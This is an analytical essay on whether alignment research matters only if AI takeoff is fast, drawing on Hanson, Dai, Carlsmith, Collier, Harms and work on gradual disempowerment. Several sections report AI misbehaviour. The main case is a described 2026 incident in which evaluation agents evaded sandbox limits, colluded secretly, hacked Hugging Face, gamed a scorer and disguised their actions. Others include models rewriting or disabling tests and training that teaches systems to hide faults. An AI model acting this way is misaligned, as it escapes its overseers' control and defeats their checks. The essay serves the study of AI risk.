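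His argument supports premise 4 only if the takeoff is both slow and spread among many projects. A six-month takeoff in a dozen rival companies would not be foom, but a court can easily take longer than that to decide one case. Hanson does expect a slower takeoff. In a 2023 statement quoted in podcast host Liron Shapira's *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he predicted a transition of roughly a decade, after which the world economy might double every few months.

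### What organizations depend on

Shapira objects that large organizations are superintelligent only in a weak sense, so controlling them tells us little about controlling an AI much smarter than any person or organization. Hanson replies in the comments that a single dominant AI exists only after foom, so Shapira can't use its intelligence to explain why its owners failed to control it earlier. This is a fair answer to someone who imagines one AI, but organizations and AI also differ in a way that matters even if there are thousands of AIs.

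Organizations depend on people. A bank that set out to harm the public would need employees to do it, and they could refuse, resign or tell a journalist. It also needs customers, and the government that regulates it needs taxpayers and police officers. Hanson credits law and competition with keeping organizations tolerable, but this dependence on people probably helps too. If AI can do the work of the employees and the police, we can't assume that the same laws will work as well.

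Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, drafted four replies to Hanson in August 2017 and later posted them as *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*. None of the reasons requires foom, and each would be enough on its own to justify urgency (hence "disjunctive").

### Whether property rights would hold

Dai first replies that property rights will probably not survive large differences in ability between people and AIs. If so, people could lose what they own whether one AI or a whole population of AIs becomes superhuman.

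The comparison with organizations gives Hanson some support. Large companies could overpower most of their neighbors, but they usually buy land instead of seizing it. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi, a writer on AI, offers an explanation that might also apply to AIs. If seizing property becomes normal, every owner has to fear being next. AIs that could own property would therefore have a reason to protect the legal system, even when they could easily rob people.

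Suppose people own 10 percent of all wealth and AIs own the rest. If the AIs seized the human share and divided it in proportion to what they already own, each would become about 11 percent richer. But the seizure might start a general fight that costs each of them half its wealth. The AIs should then leave people alone if they think the chance of a fight is above about 18 percent. If people own only 1 percent, there is less to steal, and a 2 percent chance is enough to deter the AIs. By this argument, people's property becomes safer as their share gets smaller.

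The weak point is the assumption that robbing people would make AIs fear for their own property. AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, discusses British settlers in Tasmania. Within a few decades of arriving in 1803, the settlers took nearly all the land of the Aboriginal Tasmanians, and most of the Aboriginal population died. The settlers still respected one another's property. They could rob one group without fearing that they would be next, because everyone could see who belonged to that group. People and AIs might be just as easy to tell apart.

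AIs may also have a reason for fear that the settlers lacked. An AI that expects newer models to overtake it benefits from a rule that protects those who have been overtaken. This reason disappears if AI progress stops. It is also weaker if AIs can make binding agreements with one another, for example by inspecting each other's code, because they could then agree to rob people once without ever robbing each other.

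Assadi's proposal would also change existing institutions, since AIs can't own property today. He expects it to strengthen the commercial case for alignment, because a company whose AI kept its own wages would have to convince the AI to hand over enough to pay for its training and running costs. His argument is therefore a reason for optimism about a slow takeoff, but it doesn't support premise 4.

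### Whether aligned AI could catch up

Dai's second reply concerns cost. Making sure that an AI has the right values, and keeps them, is an extra constraint on its design. He expects this to be expensive both when developers build the system and when they run it. If the first human-level AIs lack such safeguards, aligned AIs may never become competitive with them. (Vinge made a similar prediction in 1993.)

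How serious this is depends on how much alignment slows growth. Suppose aligned and misaligned systems each control half of an AI economy, and the misaligned half grows by 30 percent a year. If the aligned half grows by 20 percent, its share falls to a tenth of the economy after about 27 years. If it grows by 28 percent, that takes about 140 years, which gives people much more time to respond.

Organizations face the same problem with pollution. Filtering smoke raises a factory's costs, so competition alone favors factories that don't do it. Governments solve this by making every factory install filters or pay for the damage, so Hanson's methods can work if regulators can detect and punish violations. Both are harder with AI, because regulators can measure smoke but can't yet reliably measure an AI's goals, and the company can move to another country.

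One commenter on Dai's post pointed out that developers will pay for control anyway, because an uncontrollable AI is no use to anyone. The commenter distinguished control from full value alignment, which is probably much harder. Developers have a commercial reason to solve the control problem because customers notice when a product disobeys them. They have less reason to prevent harm to people who aren't their customers, or harm that appears only after the AI has more power. Alignment research can help with both by making safe systems cheaper and giving regulators something to measure, so Hanson's institutions would depend partly on it.

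### How fast AI's share of wealth could grow

In his third reply, Dai accepts for the sake of argument that property rights hold. He argues that AIs' control of the economy will still grow, and that a process that seems slow to AIs could be quick for us. People might have little time to solve alignment before human values guide only a very small part of the universe.

Suppose AIs direct 1 percent of the world's wealth, and this part grows by 30 percent a year while the rest grows by 5 percent. The ratio of the two parts after t years is

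(1/99) × (1.30/1.05)^t.

AIs direct half of all wealth when the ratio reaches 1, after about 21.5 years, and 90 percent when it reaches 9, after about 32 years. After ten years their share is still only 8 percent, so an observer might reasonably conclude that people remain in charge.

The result depends mainly on the difference between the growth rates. If AI-directed wealth grows by 10 percent a year instead of 30, it takes about 99 years to reach half of all wealth. In his exchange with Dai, Hanson thought rapid change was unlikely because automation has displaced jobs at a fairly steady rate for at least a century. But he also expects that the economy could double every few months after the transition to AI. If AI-directed wealth doubled every six months while the rest still grew by 5 percent a year, it would go from 1 percent to half of all wealth in about three and a half years, and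 to 90 percent in about five. Dai's third reply is therefore strongest if Hanson's forecast of growth after the transition is right.

People can become richer even as their share falls. In the first example, the part that AIs don't direct grows to nearly five times its original size in 32 years. This fits Hanson's picture of a comfortable retirement and might satisfy someone who cares only about living standards, but Dai is concerned about who decides what happens to everything else.

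Directing wealth is also different from owning it. Fund managers already direct most people's pensions, but the savers own the money and can move it elsewhere. If people owned all the shares in AI companies, they could in principle keep all the wealth that AIs direct. But they would need to be able to tell whether the AIs were serving them, and to replace any that weren't. Without that ability, they could own the wealth and still lose the benefit of it, like a child whose trust fund is run by a dishonest trustee.

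People's partial ownership could also shrink over time. Suppose people and AIs both own shares that return 30 percent a year, but people spend 4 percentage points of that on living expenses while AIs reinvest everything. The ratio of human to AI wealth then halves about every 22 years, even if the AIs steal nothing.

### Whether people could protect their minds

Dai wrote in his last reply that superintelligent AIs may follow soon after human-level ones and could find ways to change people's beliefs and values for the AIs' own benefit. He mentioned propaganda, cults and philosophical arguments. Even if his property were secure, he wrote, "I don't know how I would secure my mind" without an equally capable, aligned AI to protect him.

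Hanson could say that people already cope with persuasion by companies and governments because the persuaders compete. Advertisers face rivals' claims, and voters hear from more than one party. This works because people can judge between rival claims reasonably well. If every AI is far better at persuading than people are at judging, competition may instead reward whichever AI manipulates people most effectively. Such manipulation would also weaken Hanson's other safeguards, since courts, elections and boycotts all depend on people knowing when someone has harmed them.

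There is some evidence that the problem could start before superintelligence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AIs acting alone. Such a team might be more productive than people without AI, but its work might express different values from those its human members would have expressed by themselves. If these teams outcompete people without AI, important work could drift away from human values even while a person still approves all of it. The size of this drift is uncertain, but it would not require a fast takeoff or an AI that intends it.

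### Gradual disempowerment

Dai's four replies are separate, but Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, combine similar concerns into one mechanism. They argue that people could lose influence over society step by step, without any AI seizing power, until the loss is effectively irreversible. Institutions serve people partly because they need them, and AI could remove that need in three areas:

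- In the economy, AI replaces workers and then takes over business decisions. People lose their wages and also their say over what companies produce.
- In culture, AIs produce more and more of what people read, watch and talk about, and ideas may spread because they exploit people's weaknesses.
- In the state, AI does the work of officials and provides most of the revenue. The government may become more efficient while citizens lose their influence over it.

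Suppose a government gets 80 percent of its revenue from taxes on people's work and spending. A general strike would threaten most of its budget, so it has to listen to the strikers. If 95 percent comes from AI companies instead, the same strike threatens only 5 percent. The citizens can still vote, but the government would lose much less revenue by ignoring the result.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this with states that live on oil revenue, such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. It claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil pays for generous public benefits. Those two countries better illustrate how people can live well but have little political power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a similar outcome for all of humanity, in which people remain numerous and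 prosperous but permanently lose meaningful influence over where civilization goes. Norway is a counterexample because it became rich from oil and stayed democratic, but it already had strong democratic institutions when it found the oil.

Culture may be the least obvious part of the mechanism. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a mostly sympathetic critique, points out that cultures have so far had to keep people alive and productive, because a society that failed to do so would lose out to others. Once AI does the work, a culture that is bad for people could spread without putting its society at a disadvantage. *Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and argues that the decline begins with culture, since people's values shape how they vote and what they regulate. It claims that social media algorithms have already shifted elections and eroded trust. Researchers still dispute how large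 those effects are, so this is weak evidence that culture comes first.

Economic power influences politics and culture, and cultural change influences how people use their votes and money. In *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit therefore rejects the common reply that another area will fix the problem. People who study the economy expect the state to fix it, people who study the state expect culture to, and so on. Each answer is reasonable on its own, but the three safeguards all weaken for the same reason, that they depend less on people.

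If each of three safeguards had an independent 70 percent chance of holding, the probability that at least one would hold is about 97 percent (1 − 0.3³). But if one common cause determines whether they all hold or all fail, that probability is only 70 percent. Hanson's list of law, competition, norms and politics has the same weakness, because a common cause could make them all fail together.

### Whether people would resist

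In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) says that such scenarios leave out most of what societies do. He thinks Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse, and the people in their scenario slide toward disaster without organizing serious opposition. Historically, people have interpreted new technologies, argued about them and formed movements for and against them. He expects conflict that could redirect or reverse the trend, possibly before the most advanced AI arrives.

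Andy Hall of Stanford University makes a more specific prediction in an essay excerpted in Reason's *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026). He sees anxiety about AI among American voters but no populist backlash yet. He hypothesizes that a backlash will come if unemployment rises by two percentage points and there is a clear public story that AI is to blame. Voters who feel shut out of a boom might then stop it.

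If Hall is right, the timing supports Hanson. A rise of two points would come while people still did most of the work, so strikes, taxes and elections would still be effective. But people also need to see a cause before they resist. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) describes work by Benjamin Boudreaux and Alvin Moon on how AI could erode people's ability to make their own decisions, and Boudreaux warns that there may be no clear, dramatic moment when it happens. People may not notice that they are gradually letting AI make their decisions, even though they will notice losing their jobs. A backlash could also produce bad policy, as Hall fears, or help one country's AI companies at the expense of another's.

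Resistance therefore makes gradual disempowerment less likely, but the risk still deserves attention. Depending heavily on AI need not lead to permanent disempowerment, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines as people losing their influence and permanently losing every realistic way to regain it. A society that keeps usable alternatives to AI and the power to withdraw AI's authority would not meet this definition. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is less hopeful in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He expects people to voluntarily hand AIs more and more power, even if each AI is aligned with its user and developer, and he thinks humans are unlikely to survive this for long.

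### What alignment research could fix

Kulveit and colleagues' scenario is a serious problem for premise 4, and it also casts doubt on whether alignment research would solve everything. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told Robert Wiblin in a 2025 interview that people could lose control even if every AI did exactly what its operators told it to do.

A government might use AI to decide who receives unemployment benefits. If the AI secretly pursues its own goal, such as getting more computers, that is a failure of alignment, and better training or monitoring could fix it. But the AI might instead obey a finance minister who no longer needs the votes of the unemployed. Alignment research that makes it more obedient would then make the problem worse. The unemployed would need courts that can overrule the minister, a constitution that protects their vote, or income that the minister can't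 take away.

Much of Dai's list falls under the first kind of failure. Alignment research could make safe AI cheaper, help owners check what their AIs are doing, and give people AI advisers that protect them from manipulation and provide warnings they wouldn't otherwise get. For example, someone could ask a trustworthy adviser whether a proposed law would leave people powerless in twenty years, and oppose it if the answer is yes. Some alignment researchers think this would keep gradual disempowerment from becoming an existential threat. That seems too optimistic if only a few people control the best advisers, or if voters understand the warning but can no longer stop the law.

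The disagreement is partly about what "aligned" means. If it means that an AI does what its developer wants, a world full of aligned AI could still disempower most people. If it means that AI carries out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, as the older friendly AI programme intended, disempowering people against their wishes would be a failure of alignment. In a LessWrong discussion of gradual disempowerment, one participant called the current technical plans "necessary but not sufficient", while another replied that corrigible AI, which accepts correction from people, is meant for exactly this problem. Corrigibility helps people keep the power to correct AI, but someone still has to decide whose corrections it should accept.

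Institutional reforms have to address that question, and some may be easier to make early. The token-tax proposal would tax AI use while governments still depend on workers, because they might have no incentive to pass the tax afterwards. Hall thinks AI companies should focus on measuring job losses instead of designing a new social contract, since nobody yet knows whether mass unemployment will come. The two ideas conflict somewhat, because workers could have less power to demand anything by the time good measurements are available.

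### Whether losing control is worth preventing

Hanson's more recent statements put less weight on institutions that keep people in charge. In *AI is Acceleration*, he argues that most concerns about AI are really concerns about the future, which AI may only bring sooner. Descendants have always changed their values and eventually become able to win most conflicts with their ancestors, and he expects AIs, which he counts as our descendants, to do the same. He also expects wages to fall well below what a person needs to live once AIs can do nearly all work, and recommends that people insure against losing their jobs.

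This changes what premise 4 depends on. If wages fall that far, most people will live on investments, insurance or public benefits, which all depend on someone honoring their claims. The comfortable retirement Hanson describes is then only as safe as the property rights that Dai doubts. And if AIs will win conflicts with people, then law and competition no longer guarantee that human values guide the future. Hanson is left with his judgment that such a loss is normal and that preventing it would require unprecedented power over our descendants. He doesn't think the current order is stable anyway. In an interview with The Trajectory, a podcast about what should come after humanity, he warned that human culture is losing its ability to adapt and that a more adaptive successor will probably replace it.

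His comparison with earlier generations is reasonable up to a point. Most people don't want their great-grandparents to control their marriages or religion, and a permanent ban on changing values would probably preserve many of our mistakes. But the speed of change matters. If each generation kept 90 percent of the previous one's values, about 35 percent would remain after ten generations (0.9^10). With human generations of 25 years, that would take 250 years, longer than anyone lives. If a new generation of AI took over every year, it would take only ten years, and the people who lost control would still be alive.

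Children also grow up with human bodies and among human adults, so parents pass on a great deal without controlling them. AIs learn from human writing and may pick up some of the same things from it, but nobody knows how much will survive further training and competition. Parents can teach a child to be kind without trying to rule their descendants forever, and alignment research can have an equally limited aim, such as making sure that the first very capable AIs don't kill or rob the people who built them. Someone who agrees with Hanson about distant generations can still want that, whether the takeoff lasts six months or thirty years.

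## Check whether a slow takeoff leaves time to correct mistakes

Premise 4, that friendly AI research matters only if there is a fast takeoff, has another defense that doesn't rely on courts or markets. If AI improves gradually, developers may be able to contain each failure, study it and fix its cause before they build the next system. Aircraft engineers have learned from crashes in much the same way. A critic could conclude that AI needs special research only if it jumps from harmless to uncontrollable, because only then would developers have no chance to learn from their mistakes.

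### Whether catastrophe requires a sudden jump

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, lists five features that often come up in discussions of AI catastrophe: fast takeoff, discontinuous takeoff, concentrated takeoff, an intelligence explosion and recursive self-improvement. By recursive self-improvement he means that one system repeatedly uses its abilities to improve itself. An intelligence explosion doesn't require this, because thousands of AI systems could help to build their successors without any of them rewriting itself. Carlsmith's argument assumes none of the five features, and he disagrees with people who think catastrophe requires some combination of them.

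That argument has six steps, all of which would have to happen by 2070: (1) people become able to build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion; (2) people have strong incentives to build them; (3) systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that merely look good enough to use; (4) some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion in damage; (5) together, such systems permanently disempower nearly everyone; and (6) this amounts to an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the chance of all this at about 5 percent in 2021 and at more than 10 percent a year later.

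All six steps could happen over decades, and no single AI has to dominate. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are powerless compared with humans even though no one person or institution rules the world. He thinks people's position would be precarious after any kind of takeoff if nearly all the most capable AIs were seeking power and driving most scientific and economic growth.

He does think speed matters. A rapid takeoff leaves less time to learn from failures, and it turns the same lead into a larger advantage. If AI's abilities double every year, a project that is six months ahead has about 1.4 times the ability of its rival. If they double every month, a project with the same lead has 64 times the ability of its rival.

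Carlsmith quotes Ben Garfinkel, an AI risk researcher, for the opposing view. Garfinkel argued in 2020 that if progress is gradual and misaligned goals are a real problem, people should notice the problem well before it becomes catastrophic. They would then have time to work on solutions, and would hopefully not keep building systems that fail in the same confusing way.

Carlsmith agrees that weak systems will probably misbehave in ways that people can see and correct. He calls these failures "warning shots" and thinks they could lead to product recalls, new laws or even international bans. Accidents at nuclear plants, for example, led countries such as the United States to use much less nuclear power. But warnings don't always produce a solution. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on climate change in the 1980s, and the problem is still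 getting worse. AI developers could likewise know that their systems are unsafe and use them anyway because they expect a rival to do the same.

### The dispute over one critical try

The same disagreement came up in 2025, when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book claims that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and that humanity gets only one try at building it safely.

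Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk, objected that this claim depends on a fast takeoff, which the book barely defends. She thinks people will have more than one chance if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly quick. She noted that Yudkowsky had once expected AI to spend almost no time between the levels of a village idiot and Einstein, but people have had plenty of time to study systems in between. Yudkowsky had told her, in response to an earlier version of the review, that his arguments didn't depend on a fast takeoff.

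Max Harms, a researcher at the same institute, defended the book in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He pointed out that the AI in the book's fictional takeover can't improve itself much until after it has disempowered humanity. The authors wrote the story this way to show that their argument doesn't need an intelligence explosion.

Harms also thinks that gradual progress doesn't give anyone a second try. He compares superintelligence to an asteroid that people discover too late to try deflecting more than once. What they already know about spacecraft helps, but if the attempt fails, everyone dies. Similarly, developers may learn something from an AI that tries to take over the world and fails, but they still have no experience with one strong enough to succeed. The first AI that strong is the critical try. Harms accepts that a long period with weaker systems would help people prepare for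 it.

In a comment on Harms's post, Collier withdrew her claim that the book's argument needs foom, but she maintained that it needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first dangerous AI and the systems before it. Without one, she saw no reason why the lessons from earlier systems would have to fail. She added that the book tries to prove that everyone will certainly die, and that she would have agreed with a book that claimed only an unacceptably high chance of it.

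Collier therefore does not support premise 4. Her view even implies that gradual progress makes alignment research more useful. She explains in her review that most people in the field do this research now because they expect future systems to resemble present ones closely enough for it to be useful.

### What remains in dispute

Collier and Harms agree that nobody can correct a misaligned AI after it has taken over. They disagree about whether there will be a system that could take over if its developers failed to align it. Collier doubts that being smarter than people is enough, because a takeover also requires things like biological experiments, which take time and can fail. Success would also depend partly on the AI's opponents, who would have AI of their own. As their defenses improve, an AI would need to be more capable to take over.

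Someone could go further and deny that there will ever be one critical system. Many AIs might gradually take over more of the work of running the world, with developers correcting each version after its release, so no single release would have to be perfect. But there could still be a critical period instead of a critical try, because people could pass a point after which they can't take control back, as in gradual disempowerment, and they might not notice when they pass it.

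They also disagree about how much people can learn from weaker systems. Suppose developers would have a 50 percent chance of failing at the critical try today, but first work through ten failures in weaker systems. If each failure teaches them enough to cut the remaining risk by a tenth, the risk falls to about 17 percent (0.5 × 0.9^10). If each failure cuts it by only a hundredth, the risk is still about 45 percent. Developers get only one critical try in both cases, so Harms can be right about that while Collier is right that the earlier failures matter a great deal.

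In the book's fictional scenario, developers let an AI called Sable think for sixteen hours overnight, and it finds a way around its safeguards. Collier read this as a sudden change. A commenter replied that Sable has the same drives as earlier models, which already rewrote tests in order to pass them, and is just better at finding solutions. Collier asked why studying those earlier models wouldn't then help to contain Sable. The book's answer is that safeguards often fail when a system starts doing the same thing in a new form. For example, companies trained chatbots in English to refuse dangerous requests, and users later found that the training worked less well in Portuguese. Lessons from one system can therefore fail to carry over, but developers can also learn from that kind of failure, so the example doesn't show that the next safeguard must fail.

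Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to compare the arguments that guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast. Yampolskiy and the AI researcher Yann LeCun both treated human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagreed about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from its failures. LeCun expects countermeasures to follow each breakthrough, as they have in the past. Yampolskiy thinks this history is no guide because people may be unable to recover from even a single failure.

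### A model of catching errors

A small model shows what extra time would have to achieve. Suppose there are n generations of AI, and each has a probability e of containing a dangerous error. Developers catch a share d of these errors in time, meaning that they find the error and really fix it before it does irreversible harm. The probability of getting through all n generations without an uncaught error is

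P = (1 − e(1 − d))^n.

The table gives P when e is 0.3:

| Share of errors caught in time (d) | 2 generations | 10 generations | 40 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72% | 20% | Under 1% |
| 90% | 94% | 74% | 30% |
| 99% | 99% | 97% | 89% |

Over ten generations, raising d from 90 to 99 percent raises the chance of success from 74 to 97 percent. In this model, extra time helps if developers use it to catch more errors. But a longer takeoff can also lower the chance of success, because it may include more generations, each of which can go wrong. Developers who catch half of all errors over two generations are more likely to succeed than developers who catch 90 percent over forty. To have the same chance over forty generations, developers would have to catch about 97 percent.

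This comparison is somewhat unfair to slow takeoffs because smaller steps between generations probably introduce fewer new errors. If e were 0.03 instead of 0.3, developers who caught 90 percent of errors would have an 89 percent chance of getting through forty generations, rather than a 30 percent chance.

The model also treats every uncaught error as fatal, which is clearly false for weak systems. If only the last ten of the forty generations can do irreversible harm, developers can practice on the first thirty. At a detection rate of 90 percent, the chance of success is then 74 percent, or about 90 percent if practice has reduced e from 0.3 to 0.1. Collier's doubts about takeover also raise the chance of success. If only one uncaught error in ten is fatal, it is 97 percent over ten generations, the same as with a detection rate of 99 percent when every uncaught error is fatal.

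The assumption that generations are independent is also doubtful. One fault may persist through several generations, which gives developers more chances to find it, but later systems may be better at hiding their faults. Suppose developers catch 99 percent of errors in the first seven generations but only half in the last three. Their chance of getting through all ten generations is about 60 percent. Anyone who extrapolated from their almost perfect record after the first seven would put that chance at 97 percent.

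Yampolskiy's position also depends on the risk staying the same in each generation. He compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because people would have to keep extremely complex software free of errors for a hundred years or more. If the risk in each generation is constant, he is right that the cumulative risk eventually becomes overwhelming. Even if developers catch 99 percent of errors, the chance of getting through a thousand generations is only about 5 percent. But if they start with a 3 percent risk and halve it in each generation, they have about a 94 percent chance of never suffering an uncaught error. To do that, they would need to keep getting better at finding and fixing faults for as long as AI keeps improving.

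### Faults that training hides

Developers can also make a fault disappear from their tests without removing it. Carlsmith gives the example of training a system by penalizing it for lying. The system may learn not to lie, or it may learn only to avoid lies that people would detect. It could behave the same in tests in either case, and the training may even teach it which lies people can detect.

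Suppose a system has 100 faults, and tests reveal 80 of them. Its developers train it until it passes every test. If the training repairs all 80, 20 faults remain. If it repairs only 40 and teaches the system to conceal the other 40, 60 remain. The system passes every test in both cases, so the developers can't tell from the results how much safer it has become.

Commercial pressure makes this worse, because companies have less reason to look for faults that customers haven't noticed. Given more time, they would then produce systems that look better while the remaining faults become harder to find.

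Carlsmith also expects warning shots to become rarer as systems get more capable, whether or not anyone has solved the underlying problem. A system that understands its situation better can predict which attempts to gain power people will notice. In principle, systems might seek power openly only briefly, if at all, because the understanding that makes power useful to a system may also let it avoid getting caught. That could happen even if AI as a whole improved slowly.

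This argument goes too far if it treats every successful correction as concealment. Collier gives the example of Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became jealous and hostile toward a journalist in 2023. By September 2025, 700 million people used ChatGPT every week, but behavior like Sydney's was extremely rare. Harms replied that systems can go wrong without being openly hostile, and that newer models have encouraged users' delusions or quietly disabled tests of their own code. Developers have clearly reduced some faults while others remain, but we can't tell from this record whether a system that now behaves well also has better goals.

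### The Hugging Face incident

A serious failure in the summer of 2026 tested developers' ability to catch errors. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an internal evaluation of how well the company's models could exploit security flaws. OpenAI meant the agents to work without internet access and had not authorized separate agents to communicate. The agents got around both restrictions and then, without being told to by any human, broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

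*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an investigation that staff of METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, carried out at OpenAI over a total of six days. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected a few agents to have escaped separately. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that about 1,200 agents communicated secretly and about 700 worked together on the attack. Most of these were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

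OpenAI's timeline gives some idea of how slowly a company can notice a problem. An agent left the first unauthorized message on 12 May, and one internal team saw the messages and forbidden internet access later that month. The leaders who responded to a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how significant these signs were. They rebuilt the affected system, which deleted the messages, and restarted the evaluations. By 8 July the agents had found a new way to communicate. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alert that led to a full investigation on 19 July, 68 days after the first message. If a new generation of AI takes three months to train, this delay is about three-quarters of a generation.

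Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. Better monitoring would help with the missed signs, but it does little good if the people who see a sign don't tell the people who can stop the experiment. Hugging Face acted before OpenAI understood what had happened. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

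Much of this supports people who expect gradual correction. The agents did not cause a catastrophe, and OpenAI publicly called the incident a "warning shot". It isolated the model mainly responsible, delayed its largest training runs and began to spend more on monitoring agents' written reasoning. It also found specific causes it could work on. For example, 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed during the attack were ones no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the agents rarely gave up. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) adds that the safeguards it uses for its public products would have flagged the agents' behavior as unsafe. If so, OpenAI could have caught the problem earlier with tools it already had.

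Other findings support concerns about hidden faults. When OpenAI looked back at a training run that had contributed to the main model, it found that complex cheating had become more common during the run and that training had rewarded it. Agents had disguised what they were doing in about 7 percent of the transcripts that the outside investigators studied. Cotra says these attempts were fairly obvious and were aimed at the scorer, not at people. She thinks future agents could hide their actions much better, so this may be the last warning this clear.

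The outside investigation was also limited, because OpenAI asked for an analysis of only the week from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Cotra's team didn't see agents succeed in changing their records afterward, but she can't rule out that they did so later. Developers can't fix everything that went wrong if nobody examines the whole record.

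### Pauses and a withheld release

In September 2026, the Press Trust of India reported that another OpenAI agent had got around internet restrictions during training. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other training and some uses of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

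These decisions are good evidence that a company will sometimes accept a large commercial cost to correct a problem. OpenAI apparently found the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra before the public could use the model, which is how gradual correction should work. But agents got past a restriction again after two months of repairs, so those repairs were incomplete. Withholding a model from the public also doesn't prevent accidents inside the company, where the July incident began.

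A pause at one company doesn't make others more careful either. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon. Suppose three developers each build ten generations of dangerous AI, again each with a 0.3 probability of error. Two of the developers catch 99 percent of errors, and the third catches half. The chance that all three avoid uncaught errors is only about 19 percent, almost entirely because of the third developer.

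None of the agents in these incidents appears to have been trying to take over the world, and none had a realistic chance of doing so, so the incidents can't settle whether Harms is right about a critical try. They do count against premise 4, because serious misalignment appeared without a sudden jump to superintelligence, and the company's response included changes to how it trains and monitors its models. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right, developers will need alignment research to fix each failure before the next generation.

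## Choose which alignment research to do, and when

AI companies already pay for some alignment research, because few customers want agents that break into other companies' systems. Someone who wants to fund or do such research therefore has to work out which research the companies will leave undone, and whether to do it now or later. Both answers depend partly on how long the takeoff lasts.

### Who does the research, and which problems they see

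If takeoff lasts hours to months, the risk of an AI takeover may never become much more obvious than it is today. People who already worry about it would then have to do most of the research. If takeoff lasts years to decades, many of the same problems will appear first in systems too weak to cause a catastrophe. Companies will want to fix them and can hire far more people than the early researchers could. An independent researcher can then contribute most by predicting which problems the companies will neglect.

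Companies may also adopt some methods without outside help. Alignment researchers have proposed using AI systems to help people judge other systems' answers, or having two systems debate in front of a human judge. Anyone who already relies on AI to answer questions will probably think of simple versions of these methods. Early research on them is still useful if it shows where they stop working before companies depend on them.

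Companies mostly fix the problems that someone complains about. When a social media feed is optimized too crudely for clicks, users dislike it and the company has a reason to change it. An echo chamber is harder to notice because each user's own feed looks fine, but other people can see it and put pressure on the company. If nobody connects a harm with the feed, the company faces no pressure to fix it. The fixes that companies do make may not be much use for other AI systems. The developers of a self-driving car could add a thousand small patches until it drives well and learn almost nothing about aligning an AI that runs a laboratory.

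A slow takeoff can also leave too little time. Suppose it lasts ten years, researchers need eight years to find a reliable method, and persuading every major developer to use it takes another five. Adoption then finishes three years too late. Developers will adopt the method sooner if it adds 1 percent to the cost of training than if it needs a hundred times the computing power, so work on reducing the cost of safety methods is worthwhile at any speed of takeoff.

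### What each kind of research assumes

Four kinds of alignment research differ in how much they depend on the length of takeoff and on knowledge of the future.

| Kind of research | Effect of a takeoff over years or decades | What it has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical theory of agents | Loses some value, since later researchers can build theory around real systems | Advanced AI will reason and pursue goals somewhat like an idealized agent |
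| Specifying human values | Loses some urgency, since people may be able to correct an AI's goals as they go | People can describe a way to learn values that still works in unfamiliar situations |
| Experiments on current models | Gains value, since lessons have more time to carry over | Later systems will resemble current ones |
| AI systems that do alignment research | Gains value, since people can use such systems for longer | People can check the results |

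None of these requires a description of society after a singularity, although work on values comes closest.

The 2014 agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is the main example of mathematical theory. Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that people could start on at once, that few others were studying, that would help with aligned AI in particular, and that people could not safely hand over to machines. They considered program verification crucial but left it out because many researchers already worked on it. The agenda covers how an agent should reason about a world that contains it, how it can trust a smarter successor (Vingean reflection), and how to make it accept correction. A small version of the correction problem is to find preferences that make an agent shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to cause or prevent the press.

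Soares and Fallenstein explain what such theory is for with an example from chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play the game, because chess moves don't follow necessarily from one another as the steps of a calculation do. In 1950, Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer can do this, but the idea gave programmers something for their practical programs to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein want a similar foundation for general intelligence, and expect it to help whether smarter-than-human AI arrives in ten years or a hundred.

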